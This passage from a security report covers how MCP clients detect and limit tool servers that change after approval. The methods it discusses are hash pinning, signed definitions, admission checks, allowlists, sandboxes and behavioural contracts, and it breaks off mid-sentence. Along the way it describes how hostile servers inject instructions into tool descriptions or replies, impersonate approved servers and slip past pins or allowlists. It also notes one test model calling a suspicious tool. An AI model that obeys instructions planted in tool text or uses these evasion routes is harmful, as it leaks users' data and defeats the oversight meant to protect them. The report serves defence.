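"name":"send_invoice"}
```

The client applies SHA-256, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. Suppose Harrow adds one sentence to its description. The hashes in this table are invented, but real ones would look just as unrelated:

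| Description | Start of the hash |
|---|---|
| Create an invoice and email it to a customer. | `7c1e40b9…` |
| Create an invoice and email it to a customer. Include the customer's tax number. | `e25a9f03…` |

The chance that two different definitions share a hash by accident is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77.

A hash doesn't show what changed, so the client needs the stored copy to show the office the old and new text side by side. mcp-warden also labels each difference, such as a new tool or an argument that is no longer required. It runs its check whenever a developer submits a change to a project, and stops the build if anything differs. Checking at build time suits packages better than remote servers, which can change between builds.

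The client also needs a rule for when a check hits an error, for example because the server sends a malformed list. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification requires every component to deny on error. If a client allowed the call instead, a hostile operator could get past the pin by causing errors.

### Which fields the hash should cover

The obvious choice is to hash what the user saw, usually the tool's name and description. In a personal project, the developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested this choice against wider ones, using eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. These results are for hashes that ignore field order and treat equivalent schemas as equal:

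| What the client hashes | Harmful changes found (of 8) | False alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| All fields that the official kit defines | 6 | 1 |
| The whole definition as received | 7 | 1 |

A hash of the name and description misses changes to the input schema, the display title, and the annotations that a host may use to decide whether to ask for confirmation. It also misses `x-mcp-header`, a setting added to MCP in July 2026 that copies an argument's value into the header of the web request. Model Context Protocol warns developers not to use it for passwords or personal data, because intermediaries on the network can read these headers. If Harrow applied it to `customer_email`, those intermediaries could read customers' email addresses, and the description the office sees would not change.

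Some clients also remove invisible characters and extra spaces from the text before hashing it. In jkelly-dev1's test, this eliminated the last false alarm but also hid one of the harmful changes, in which invisible characters made the description look different to a person than to the model. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format for signed definitions, avoids this problem by keeping all characters as they are.

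Every kind of hash failed to detect one harmful change. The approved schema referred to a document on another website, and somebody edited that document without changing the definition, so the hashes stayed the same. A client can refuse to pin definitions with such references, or it can download the documents and pin them too.

The official Python SDK discards any field it doesn't recognize when it reads a definition. A hash of the SDK's output won't cover those fields, so a client should hash the original message instead.

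In 120 calls to two models, jkelly-dev1 found that most changes to fields the user doesn't see did not affect what the models did. The exception was a schema with a new argument that pointed to an outside address. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six but left the new argument empty. A host therefore cannot rely on the model to catch a bad schema. The test changes were few and hand-picked, so "7 of 8" does not estimate the share of real attacks a pin would detect.

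### When the client compares, and under which name

A pin has no effect until the client looks at the tool list again, and the server suggests how long the client may wait. jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a tool right after approval, with 12 calls 30 seconds apart:

| How long the client reuses its copy of the list | List requests | Calls made after the change, before the client noticed |
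|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, as the server suggested | 2 | 9 |
| At most one minute | 6 | 1 |
| Not at all | 12 | 0 |

The Python kit caps the server's figure at 24 hours, which still leaves a full day of calls exposed. A one-minute limit prevented most of the exposure with half as many requests as checking every time.

The client must also store the pin under an identity that the server can't choose. If the client uses the name the server reports, an impostor can report Harrow's name, copy the definition of `send_invoice`, and inherit the office's approval. In jkelly-dev1's test, such an impostor matched the pin exactly. It is safer to use the address or start command in the host's configuration, although someone who takes over Harrow's domain would still control the server at that address.

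### If the first copy was already harmful

Pinning a poisoned definition keeps the poisoned version in place. As jkelly-dev1 points out, a pin proves only that the definition is unchanged, not that it is safe. The pin can also delay a repair, because the client will flag the corrected definition as a change and may block it until someone approves it.

The first copy therefore needs its own review. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that controls MCP traffic, rejects automatic pinning as a security risk when a version is first seen, and requires an administrator to approve each new hash. The security company Trail of Bits offers a wrapper, mcp-context-protector, that pins on first use and requires manual approval for updates. Both approaches detect later changes equally well, but a person who approves the first copy has at least one chance to notice hidden instructions.

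### Pins on packages and their dependencies

A pin on the definition covers none of the code. For a server that the office runs on its own computer, it can pin the software as well, at three levels of strictness:

| What the office pins | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The text the model reads | All of the code |
| Package version, such as 1.4.2 | The release that the computer requests | The packages it depends on |
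| Package contents, by hash | Harrow's own files, byte for byte | The packages it depends on |
| Full dependency tree, by hash | Harrow's files and every package beneath them | Online services and data that the program uses |

A hash of the contents is stricter than a version number because it doesn't rely on the publisher to keep each release unchanged. For example, the owner of a Git repository can move a version tag to different code. With a remote server, users can pin only the tool definition, not the code behind it.

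Pinning an MCP server to an exact version is common advice, but it leaves a separate risk in the packages the server depends on. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* recommends pinning and says that a pinned version "cannot be silently swapped underneath", which may hold for the named package itself. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes a 2025 attack in which someone published harmful versions of 18 npm packages, including the widely used `debug` and `chalk`. The official TypeScript SDK for MCP depended indirectly on the compromised packages, so a server built with it could pick up a harmful one without its developer releasing a new version.

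### Corelight's tests of pinned servers

Corelight measured how much a pinned server's dependencies change, as Zorz reported in November 2026. On one administrator's workstation, AI coding assistants started MCP servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages. Every configuration entry named an exact release, package version or Git commit.

Over five weeks, one of these servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies while its configuration and version number stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library and the MCP kit. The server's project provided a lockfile with hashes, but the launcher didn't use it and looked up the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

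The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the launcher had still built 19 environments for the same release, roughly one every two days. If a harmful dependency stays available for six hours and the launcher rebuilds once every 48 hours, the chance that a rebuild falls in those six hours is:

`6 / 48 = 12.5%`

A single workstation would probably not install the harmful code, but about 12 out of 100 independent workstations would. The servers on Corelight's workstation had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so even one infection could do serious damage.

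Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build. The sample wasn't random, and Corelight sells security products, so the two-thirds share may not hold for MCP servers in general. The changes it recorded were ordinary updates, not attacks.

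Corelight then froze five servers. It fixed each to a Git commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, started it directly rather than through the launcher, and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. Although the test was short, the packages should stay the same because nothing in this setup would fetch new ones later.

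A frozen server keeps its old flaws. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have installed that day. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five security notices for the official TypeScript kit from 20 October 2026. One flaw, in servers built with versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0, could send one client's answers to another. A company that froze its remote server at 2.2.0 would keep that flaw until it updated the kit and also changed the server's own code, as the fix requires.

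James Lagermann, who ran Corelight's tests, checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning. The security company Bishop Fox advises reviewing a package again before moving its pin to a newer version. Doing both is sensible, but a small office may have no one to do the work, and would then have to choose between keeping old flaws and installing unreviewed updates.

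### What a signature adds to a pin

An honest update from Harrow and a forged one both fail to match a pin, but a signature can distinguish them. Harrow creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It signs each release with the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

Signature checks work well against impostors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) points out that npm, PyPI and the makers of browser extensions moved towards stronger signing and publisher checks after attackers abused their openness. If clients had required a signature from Postmark's key on anything presented as Postmark's server, they would have rejected the outside developer's `postmark-mcp` from its first version.

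Signing doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, because a signature "proves only who published the exact bytes" (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*). If Harrow signs an update that sends customers' payments to another account, the signature is still valid.

A thief who has Harrow's private key can also sign updates, and so can a company that buys Harrow and gets its key. In the Postman attack, the worm could have signed the infected releases as Postman if a signing key had been stored beside the stolen publishing token. Keeping the key on separate hardware makes it harder to steal, but a hijacked build could still submit harmful code for signing.

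### ETDI: signed definitions and a new approval for each change

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a signature with a pin. The provider signs the whole tool definition, which contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The client gets the provider's public key bundled with the host application, from a trusted key registry, or through a certificate system like the one websites use.

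The client then acts on what it finds:

| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A missing or invalid signature | Hides the tool, warns the user or blocks it |
| A valid definition of a tool it has never seen | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version with the same content | Allows the tool |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs possible tampering and asks again |
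| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on the host's policy |

After each approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the content. Comparing the current hash with the stored one catches a provider who edits the content without changing the version number. Signatures on older versions remain valid, so an attacker could offer an old definition with a known flaw, and a host that only logs a warning about the older version would accept it.

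Bhatt and colleagues also describe a variant that uses OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to an account. An identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts, issues each tool a signed token. The token contains the tool's identity, version and scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". To let `send_invoice` also read the office's contact list, Harrow would need a new scope, a new version and the office's approval. The identity provider can also revoke the tool's credentials after a theft, which a plain signature doesn't allow.

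ETDI is also meant to cover changes to the service behind the tool definition. The provider can include a hash of its API contract, a document that lists the requests the service accepts and the responses it returns. Changing the contract changes the hash, which requires a new version. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to make provider-side changes visible to the user.

That holds only for changes the provider writes into the contract. The wallpaper tool in the paper's example could start uploading documents while its definition, declared permissions and API contract all stayed the same, so nothing would prompt an ETDI client to request approval again. Software on the user's computer would have to enforce the declared permissions by blocking the tool from opening those documents.

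Bhatt and colleagues published a working prototype, but they did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many extra prompts it causes. They acknowledge that key management, slower calls and repeated approvals could hinder adoption. Judging by Banerjee's count for a similar rule, the prompts could be frequent enough that users start accepting them without reading them.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission: a signed document before the first call

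*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that hosts check an attestation, a signed statement about a server, before they call any of the server's tools. It comes from Enclawed, a company that makes a security-focused agent system. The company wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without gaining access to every tool they offer.

Under the proposal, a server publishes a small JSON document at a fixed address on its domain. The document contains the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may receive. The host keeps a list of the keys it trusts and the clearance levels each key may certify. In the stricter of Enclawed's two editions, the host locks this list at startup, so nobody can add a key while the agent is running.

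The host applies eight rules in order and refuses the server at the first failure:

1. The document is readable and declares that it describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and the identifier of the key that made it.
3. That key is on the host's list.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key may certify the stated clearance.
6. The signature matches the document's content.
7. The stated clearance is at least as high as the data requires.
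8. If the document names particular hosts, the client is connected to one of them.

Suppose the office classes its invoices as "confidential", but Harrow claims only "internal" in its document. The server then fails the seventh rule. If Harrow changes the claim to "confidential" without a new signature, the server fails the sixth. If Harrow signs the new claim with a key authorized to certify only "internal", the server fails the fifth.

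Even after a server passes, the host allows only the tools on its list for that server, and refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. The host repeats the document check at every call. The strict edition blocks a server that fails, while the open edition warns and leaves the decision to the host. Both editions log the result, and a hash links each log entry to the one before it, so a later deletion would be visible.

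Metere reports that the software passed all 48 tests. In these tests, the host refused all 31 disguised tool names and all 12 invalid documents, and accepted both valid documents. Work on the tests also revealed that an earlier version could accept a valid document from the wrong host, so Metere added the eighth rule.

In a larger test, Metere had the language model Llama 3.2 invent attacks. The model produced 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused every one without sending a request. A correctly written host would refuse any number of these attempts, because it accepts only exact matches for tool names and the model had no trusted key for signing documents. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but none of them involved a server that passed the host's checks and then changed.

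The signed document was also not used in the case that motivated the work, because Google does not publish one. Enclawed's software skips that check for Google's servers and relies on its own signed configuration and list of permitted tools. In a live test with Gmail, the host let the model use a tool that was permitted and blocked one that was not.

Metere calls the check a "point-in-time guarantee" and leaves later changes to a separate monitor. The document contains neither the tool definitions nor a hash of them, so Harrow could reword `send_invoice` or replace its code and still pass all eight rules. A new owner with Harrow's key would pass too. The document has no expiry date, and if a key is stolen, the host has no way to find out before the key expires. Metere lists both problems as future work.

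The document does give a monitor a verified identity for the server. The host could store its pin for `send_invoice` under that identity rather than under a name that an impostor can copy.

### Registries that store signed tool lists

*OpenAgenet* (2026) describes a registry that, unlike the official one, could help a client check the tool definitions a server sends. A publisher hashes its server's tool list, combines the hash with the server's address and version, and signs the combination. A client that finds Harrow in this registry could hash the live tool list and compare the result with the publisher's hash.

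This gives the client a reference copy at its first connection, which an ordinary pin can't do. But Harrow supplies the hash itself, and the registry checks whether the record is complete and whether Harrow controls what it registers. A tool list that was harmful when Harrow registered it will still match the hash. *OpenAgenet* warns that publication does not grant permission to use a server, and that a successful connection does not mean the server will stay available or in good standing.

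*SMCP* (2026), another registry design, records a hash of each agent's code or model. For each MCP server, it records the operator, a description of what the server can do and a sensitivity level, but no code hash. Outsiders would find it hard to verify such a hash for an ordinary remote server, because they see only its answers.

### Pinning in clients and proposals to change MCP

Tool definitions in the July 2026 specification have no field for a hash, signature or version. Clients could still compute their own hashes, but *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 Elastic Security Labs finding that most clients don't ask for approval again when a description changes. Shen and colleagues' finding is consistent with this. A user who wants pins may therefore need a separate program such as mcp-context-protector.

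SEP-1766, one of several proposed changes to MCP, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, whose developers decided to build the feature into their product without waiting. The published hash would be useful as a version label, but a hostile server could send new text with the old hash, so the client would still have to compute the hash from the text it receives.

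In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed five other open proposals, all about annotations, including a draft on trust and sensitivity written by people at GitHub and OpenAI. New annotations could help a host decide which calls need confirmation, but a hostile server could rewrite them too.

Metere has submitted a companion proposal, SEP-2809, to the MCP project for the signed admission document. Outside the project, Sharif has written a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has sections on signing tool definitions, pinning them and detecting rug pulls. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no official standing.

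The MCP project has also set up a Security Interest Group to examine proposals and pass them to the teams responsible. The group's charter covers attestation, package integrity, and changes to a server after approval. It leaves open whether such a change counts as "versioning, re-approval, or security events". Until the project decides, one host may load Harrow's reworded description without a warning while another blocks the tool, and both will comply with the specification.

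## Allowlists and limits on what an approved server can do

An allowlist names the only servers, tools or addresses that an agent may use. A company can enforce one without any change to MCP, and the list keeps out servers that nobody has reviewed. It is much weaker against a server that passes review and changes later, because that server usually keeps its approved name, command or address. A company therefore also needs controls that limit the harm even if nobody notices the change.

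### What an entry can name

How much drift an allowlist blocks depends on what its entries describe. The architecture office could approve Harrow's invoicing tool in any of these ways:

| What the entry names | Example | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | `harrow` | Servers with other labels | Any server that a user labels `harrow` |
| Publisher | Everything from Harrow's account | Other publishers' servers | Every new release from that account |
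| Package and version | Version 1.4.2 of Harrow's package | Other releases | New dependencies, and changes at Harrow's own service |
| Address | `https://mcp.harrow.example/*` | A move to another host | New code, text or owners at the same address |
| Tool | `send_invoice` | A tool that Harrow adds later | New text or behaviour under the old name |
| Argument pattern | Known customers, amounts up to 5,000 | Calls outside those limits | Misuse of a permitted call |

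Wildcards can undo the benefit of naming tools. Claude Code Internals, an unofficial guide, shows a permission rule for a single GitHub tool and a wildcard rule for every tool on a Slack server. If Harrow added a tool called `export_customers`, Claude Code would by default ask the user before running it under a rule that names only `send_invoice`, but with a wildcard rule the user would already have approved it.

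The company also has to choose where to enforce the list. A client can check the command or address it is about to use, but a developer can avoid that check by installing a different client. A gateway, a company-run program that relays tool calls, can check tool names and arguments for every client connected through it. A private registry controls which servers people find, and a firewall or proxy controls which addresses their computers can reach. The firewall or proxy covers every program on those computers, but it usually can't identify the tool called in an encrypted request.

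*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes private registries or gateways as central points of control. Companies can also combine central approval with client allowlists. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a setup in which an administrator approves servers in a company catalogue and the client's allowlist permits a JFrog guard program.

### What GitHub Copilot and Claude Code match on

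An allowlist for MCP servers became generally available to companies that use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on 6 August 2026, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). It works in the Copilot app, the command-line version and VS Code. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains Claude Code's settings, which have the same names.

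Both products match a remote server by its address and a local one by the exact command and arguments that start it. Both also accept a label, but the two companies warn that labels are not a security control, because users choose them. The products differ in other ways:

| | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| If several allowlists apply | A server must be on all of them | The lists merge, unless an administrator makes the company's list the only one |
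| Servers that need no entry | Built-in servers | Built-in servers and most servers that the company itself supplies |
| Servers the list does not reach | In cloud sessions, those defined in a repository's custom agent profile | Connectors that the desktop app supplies, which have separate controls |

The first difference matters most because any user can extend a Claude Code allowlist if the administrator doesn't also set the accompanying lock. In Copilot, an additional list can only remove servers, although a company can let its teams replace the central list. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* recommends addressing the gap in Copilot's cloud sessions by using the firewall to block the domains that those servers need to start.

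GitHub also offers an older method, in which a company hosts a private registry and restricts users to the servers in it. This method checks only a server's name or identifier, and users can bypass it by editing configuration files, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*. GitHub recommends the managed settings file instead.

### Allowlists against a server that changes

An allowlist would probably still have allowed `postmark-mcp` after it began copying email to an outsider. An entry for the command `npx -y postmark-mcp` matches both the clean and the harmful releases. Both clients compare every argument, so an entry that included version 1.0.15 would have worked as a version pin, blocking a command that named 1.0.16 until an administrator edited the list.

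The official examples are looser because they don't pin a version. GitHub's sample list approves `@playwright/mcp@latest`, which covers every future release of that browser tool, and Anthropic's approves a file server without any version. The samples are meant to illustrate the format, but an administrator who copies them approves future releases in advance.

A server allowlisted by its exact command can still change. Claude Code does not compare the environment variables in a server's configuration with the allowlist, and Anthropic warns that some of these variables change what the program loads when it starts. An administrator can prevent such changes by supplying the whole configuration centrally.

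An allowlist of addresses blocks a client whose configuration now points to a new host. Judging by Kraishan's census, this would mainly interrupt legitimate migrations, though each one is a reasonable time for a review. The list would not block a stranger who bought Harrow's expired domain. Nor would it reveal that Harrow's server had begun forwarding invoices to a second machine, because the office's client still connects to the first.

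If Harrow starts selling its customers' invoices to a competitor, no allowlist entry can block the misuse without also blocking the tool. The label, publisher, address, tool and arguments of each call are all correct, and the office meant to send Harrow that data.

### Credentials and data

The first way to limit the damage a server can do is to give it less access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, illustrates the risk of broad access with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent.

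For `send_invoice`, the office could issue a token that creates invoices but can't read old ones or change the bank details on file. This protects against a stolen token or a misled model, but not against Harrow, which runs the service that checks the token and already stores the invoices.

The credentials that Harrow holds for other services matter more. If Harrow sends invoices through the office's mailbox, a token with full access would let a hostile owner read all the office's mail, whereas a send-only token would not. Better still, Harrow could return the finished invoice for the office to send, and would then need no access to the mailbox.

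The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends. A 15-minute token is of little use to a thief who copies it after it has expired. But if the client renews the token automatically, as in the workflow that Arcade described, an approved server that becomes harmful will keep receiving valid tokens. To prevent this, the office would have to issue a token for each billing run and refuse to renew it afterwards.

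### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that a process can use. Copilot administrators can require one for local MCP servers, prevent users from turning it off, and stop the agent from working if the sandbox is unavailable. If Harrow's package ran in a sandbox whose rules blocked the folders containing the office's drawings and stored passwords, a harmful update could not read those files. GitHub states that remote servers do not run in the local sandbox, so it does not restrict code that runs on Harrow's machines.

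Limits on outgoing traffic would have helped against some known attacks but not others. The harmful update to `mcp-runcommand-server` connected to the attacker's machine, so a rule that allowed only approved destinations could have blocked the connection if it also covered the installer. The `postmark-mcp` attack put the hidden recipient in an ordinary request to Postmark, the one destination that any such rule would have allowed.

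The invoicing package has the same weakness. Blocking all outgoing traffic would break it, because it must reach Harrow to work, and a rule that permits only Harrow's address would let a harmful version send Harrow anything it could read. In Copilot's command-line version, the rules are also harder to enforce on Windows, where the traffic filter works only if the program uses the proxy settings. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox stops a program from bypassing the filter.

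### Separating secrets from outside access

A harmful server can do more damage if the same agent also has access to private data through another server. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of GitHub's MCP server. Users gave it blanket permission to act for them, so a malicious tool could read their private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

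The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and preferring local servers for private data. The office could run `send_invoice` in a session that has the customer list but no access to contracts, personnel files or general web browsing. If Harrow then reworded the tool's description to request a contract, the model would have no tool that could fetch one.

Such limits make an assistant less convenient to use. If it can't open contracts, for example, it can't work out the next invoice from a contract's payment schedule. Someone would have to give it the amount and the customer, or a second agent could pass it just those two fields. The six agencies recommend strict boundaries at such handoffs.

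### Confirming actions that are hard to undo

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Copilot has an "ask" rule that requires approval each time, even if the user has approved the same operation before or turned on automatic approval. The rules cover shell commands, file access and web domains. GitHub lists no equivalent for the arguments of an MCP tool, so a limit on invoice amounts would have to be enforced by a gateway.

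For an invoice, the timing of the confirmation matters as much as its wording. The call doesn't show the bank account that Harrow will print, but if Harrow returns a draft, the office can compare the account number with its own records before sending the invoice. That check would catch a false account number even if the office didn't know that Harrow's code had changed. It can't stop Harrow from separately emailing a false invoice to customers whose addresses it already has.

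### Removing a server quickly

Once the office learns that Harrow has turned harmful, the time it takes to block the server depends on how the removal reaches each client. Copilot fetches the company's settings at sign-in and refreshes them hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). The Harrow customer that makes 40 calls over an eight-hour workday could make up to five more during a one-hour delay. Requiring a fresh copy of the settings at startup stops a restarted client from using an old policy, but users then need a network connection to start work.

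When an administrator removes a centrally supplied server, Claude Code disconnects it from a running interactive session once the session reads the new settings, but an unattended run keeps the server until the run finishes. For servers that users added themselves, Anthropic describes checks when Claude Code loads or reconnects a server. An administrator who removes a server in an emergency should also have users restart their sessions and block the server's address on the company's network.

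Removing a server from the allowlist does not cancel any credentials. MCP's authorization rules rely on access tokens but do not specify how to revoke them, as the NSA points out. The office has to revoke Harrow's access at each service that granted it, such as the office's email provider, and replace any password that a local package could have read. Asking Harrow to cancel a token for its own service would achieve little if Harrow is the attacker, and revoking access does not recover invoices that Harrow has already received.

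### Official guidance and actual use

The NSA's guidance, released in May 2026, warns that an approved server's abilities or access to data can often change without a new approval, and that users are often unaware of the change. Besides sandboxes and a filtering proxy, it recommends an inventory of all MCP servers with their versions, and regular network scans for unauthorized ones. The six agencies recommend an allowlist of tools and versions that are "regularly verified as secure". They also warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit the outdated decision.

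They recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most companies would like. A tool that sends customers' data and payment details to an outside company hardly fits that description.

Other security bodies recommend similar controls. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* calls for company allowlists, registries and signed software against "capability drift and rug pulls". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes unapproved servers and permissions that grow over time in its beta list of the ten main risks for MCP. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) also recommends sandboxed clients and human oversight. These recommendations rest on general security practice, and neither the NSA nor the six agencies give figures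 for how much harm the controls prevent.

There is little evidence on how companies manage their agents. TechInformed reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April 2026, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous year. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, which covered agents in general. The results suggest that many companies could not write a complete allowlist today, but do not show how many have tried.

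### What a strict list costs

Every entry takes work, and exact entries take more because each update needs a new entry. At the rate in Bharti's registry data, the office's 20 servers would produce about 8.8 changes a month. If each review took half an hour, the reviews would take more than four hours a month, and employees would have to wait for each new version until it was reviewed.

Some people will not wait for a server to be approved. OWASP uses the term "shadow MCP servers" for unapproved servers that developers and researchers set up for experiments or convenience, often with default passwords and loose permissions. Microsoft's *MCP09* warns that people easily forget these servers and that attackers can still reach them. An employee who connects an unreviewed invoicing tool from a personal laptop has none of the office's protections. An overly strict list can therefore leave the office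 worse off than a looser one that people follow.

When a new policy blocks a server that someone already uses in Claude Code, the server disappears from the user's list without a warning. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users in advance. Claude Code can also record which servers and tools people use, which helps a company review the popular ones first.

Cline, which makes another coding agent, recommends that most companies use an allowlist instead of blocking all local servers, so that developers keep useful tools. A reasonable compromise for a small office is to keep a short list of exact versions for tools that handle money or private data, and to quickly review tools that handle only public data. A date converter in a sandbox with no network access can do little harm even if it changes, so the office can spend most of its reviewing time on `send_invoice`.

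## Testing a tool against a record of its past behaviour

A pin can't detect a change in a remote server's code, and an allowlist only limits the damage such a change can do. To find out whether `send_invoice` still works as it did in March, the office has to call it and compare what happens with a written expectation, which most MCP tools lack.

### A behavioural contract for `send_invoice`

A behavioural contract is a testable statement of what a tool should accept, return and affect. It covers allowed inputs, properties of the output, permitted side effects, and reference answers to chosen calls. For `send_invoice`, the office could write:

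| Part | Clause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | The amount is above zero | Send −5, and expect an error and no invoice |
| Output | The invoice shows the requested amount and the office's bank account | Bill a test customer and read the invoice |
| Output | "Sent" means that an email has gone out | Look in the test customer's mailbox |
| Side effects | The call creates one invoice and sends one email, and changes nothing else | Compare the account's records and the mail log before and after |
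| Reference answer | Billing the test customer €100 gives a total of €121 with tax | Repeat the call and compare |

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote contracts like this for the simulated tools in AI agent benchmarks. One tool, which adds mobile data to a phone line, is documented as checking that the line is active. They wrote a clause requiring this check and called the tool for a suspended line. The tool added 40 gigabytes, billed $80 and reported success, because someone had disabled the check in the code.

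Another benchmark returned "executed successfully" when agents submitted changes to patient records, although its code never wrote the changes. The office's tests therefore need evidence from outside the tool's reply, such as the test customer's mailbox.

A contract clause is useful only if some test call triggers the fault it describes. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in tools, and their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the contract had a clause for the fault, but no test call revealed it.

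The contract should also leave Harrow free to rewrite its code. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) uses behavioural contracts to judge bug fixes in MCP software. These contracts list what an outside observer should see after the repair and which working behaviour must survive, but they don't require the original developer's fix.

### How this differs from testing an ordinary web service

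Software teams have tested web services against contracts for decades. Typically, the team that runs a service and the team that uses it agree on the requests and responses, then run tests before each release. Chen and colleagues trace their method, ProbeID, to proposals from 2003 and 2005 for registries that test a service when it is listed or looked up. Another forerunner is Diffy, which Twitter released in 2015. It sends the same requests to a new version of a service and to two copies of the trusted version. Diffy treats any differences between the two trusted copies' responses, such as timestamps, as noise and discounts them.

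Those tests mostly help honest developers find mistakes. An MCP operator may want to pass the tests and cheat afterwards, so the office can't let Harrow run them or see them in advance.

Another difference is that a model reads the whole reply, whereas an ordinary program picks out the fields it needs and ignores the rest. If Harrow added "Please also send the customer list" to a reply, an ordinary client would probably discard the sentence, but an agent might act on it. The contract therefore has to cover free text as well as fields.

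Some tools also have many correct answers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts for whole agents. These contracts accept any outcome from a defined class, including a justified refusal, instead of one exact answer. A contract for a weather tool could similarly require its temperature for Lisbon to be within three degrees of a second source's.

### Comparing tools with their own descriptions

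For most servers, the closest thing to a published contract is a description. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with their source code. They used a language model to list the features in each, then measured how much of the code's functionality the documentation covered. It covered less than 80% for 1,393 servers (13.6%). The documentation of one server, `longport-mcp`, left out functions that place and cancel real trades.

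*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for individual tools. It counts a tool as inconsistent if the code does something different from its description or has side effects that the description doesn't mention. The study's checker flagged 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools that had a description. The most common fault was a function that was described but missing from the code. About a quarter of the flagged tools had undeclared side effects.

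The true share is probably higher. In a hand check of 400 tools, 8 of the 200 flagged ones turned out to be consistent, and 5 of the 200 unflagged ones turned out to be inconsistent. If the sample was typical, the checker missed about 380 inconsistent tools among the 15,123 it did not flag, and the share is closer to 13%.

Both studies need source code, which the office doesn't have for a remote server. Other methods run the tool instead. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends calls that fit a tool's schema and looks for evidence of security flaws in the server's behaviour. This avoids some false alarms from scanners that only read text, which may mistake a placeholder for a leaked password. *FlowGuard* reports 523 findings on 326 real servers. *MCPShield* (2026) generates test calls from a tool's definition and checks whether the tool behaves as declared before the agent uses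 it.

These methods are useful for the first copy of a tool because they don't need an earlier record, but they are weaker against drift. If Harrow started printing a different bank account on invoices, `send_invoice` would still match its description, "Create an invoice and email it to a customer."

### How ProbeID compares answers

ProbeID relies on reference answers. It can check whether the one server behind an approved name still behaves as recorded, or find the approved tool among several with the same description. It works in six steps:

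1. At approval, generate test calls from the input schema, using boundary values, listed options, and required and optional fields. Store these calls, called probes, with the tool's answers.
2. Remove fields that normally change on every call. ProbeID has a list of twelve names, including `timestamp`, `request_id` and `id`. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places.
3. Repeat the calls to measure how much the tool's answers vary on their own.
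4. At a later check, secretly draw some of the stored probes at random and send them to each candidate.
5. Measure the distance between each new answer and the stored one, from 0 (identical) to 1, and average the distances for each candidate.
6. Accept the nearest candidate if it passes two thresholds. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no match.

The distance between two single values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. For an answer with several fields, ProbeID averages the distances across all fields, counting a missing field as 1. Suppose Harrow returns a draft invoice with five fields: customer, amount, currency, bank account and payment terms. If only the bank account differs, the distance is 1/5, or 0.2. An exact comparison would give this answer a distance of 1.

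ProbeID also compares the status (success or error) and any visible change in stored data. It combines the distances like this:

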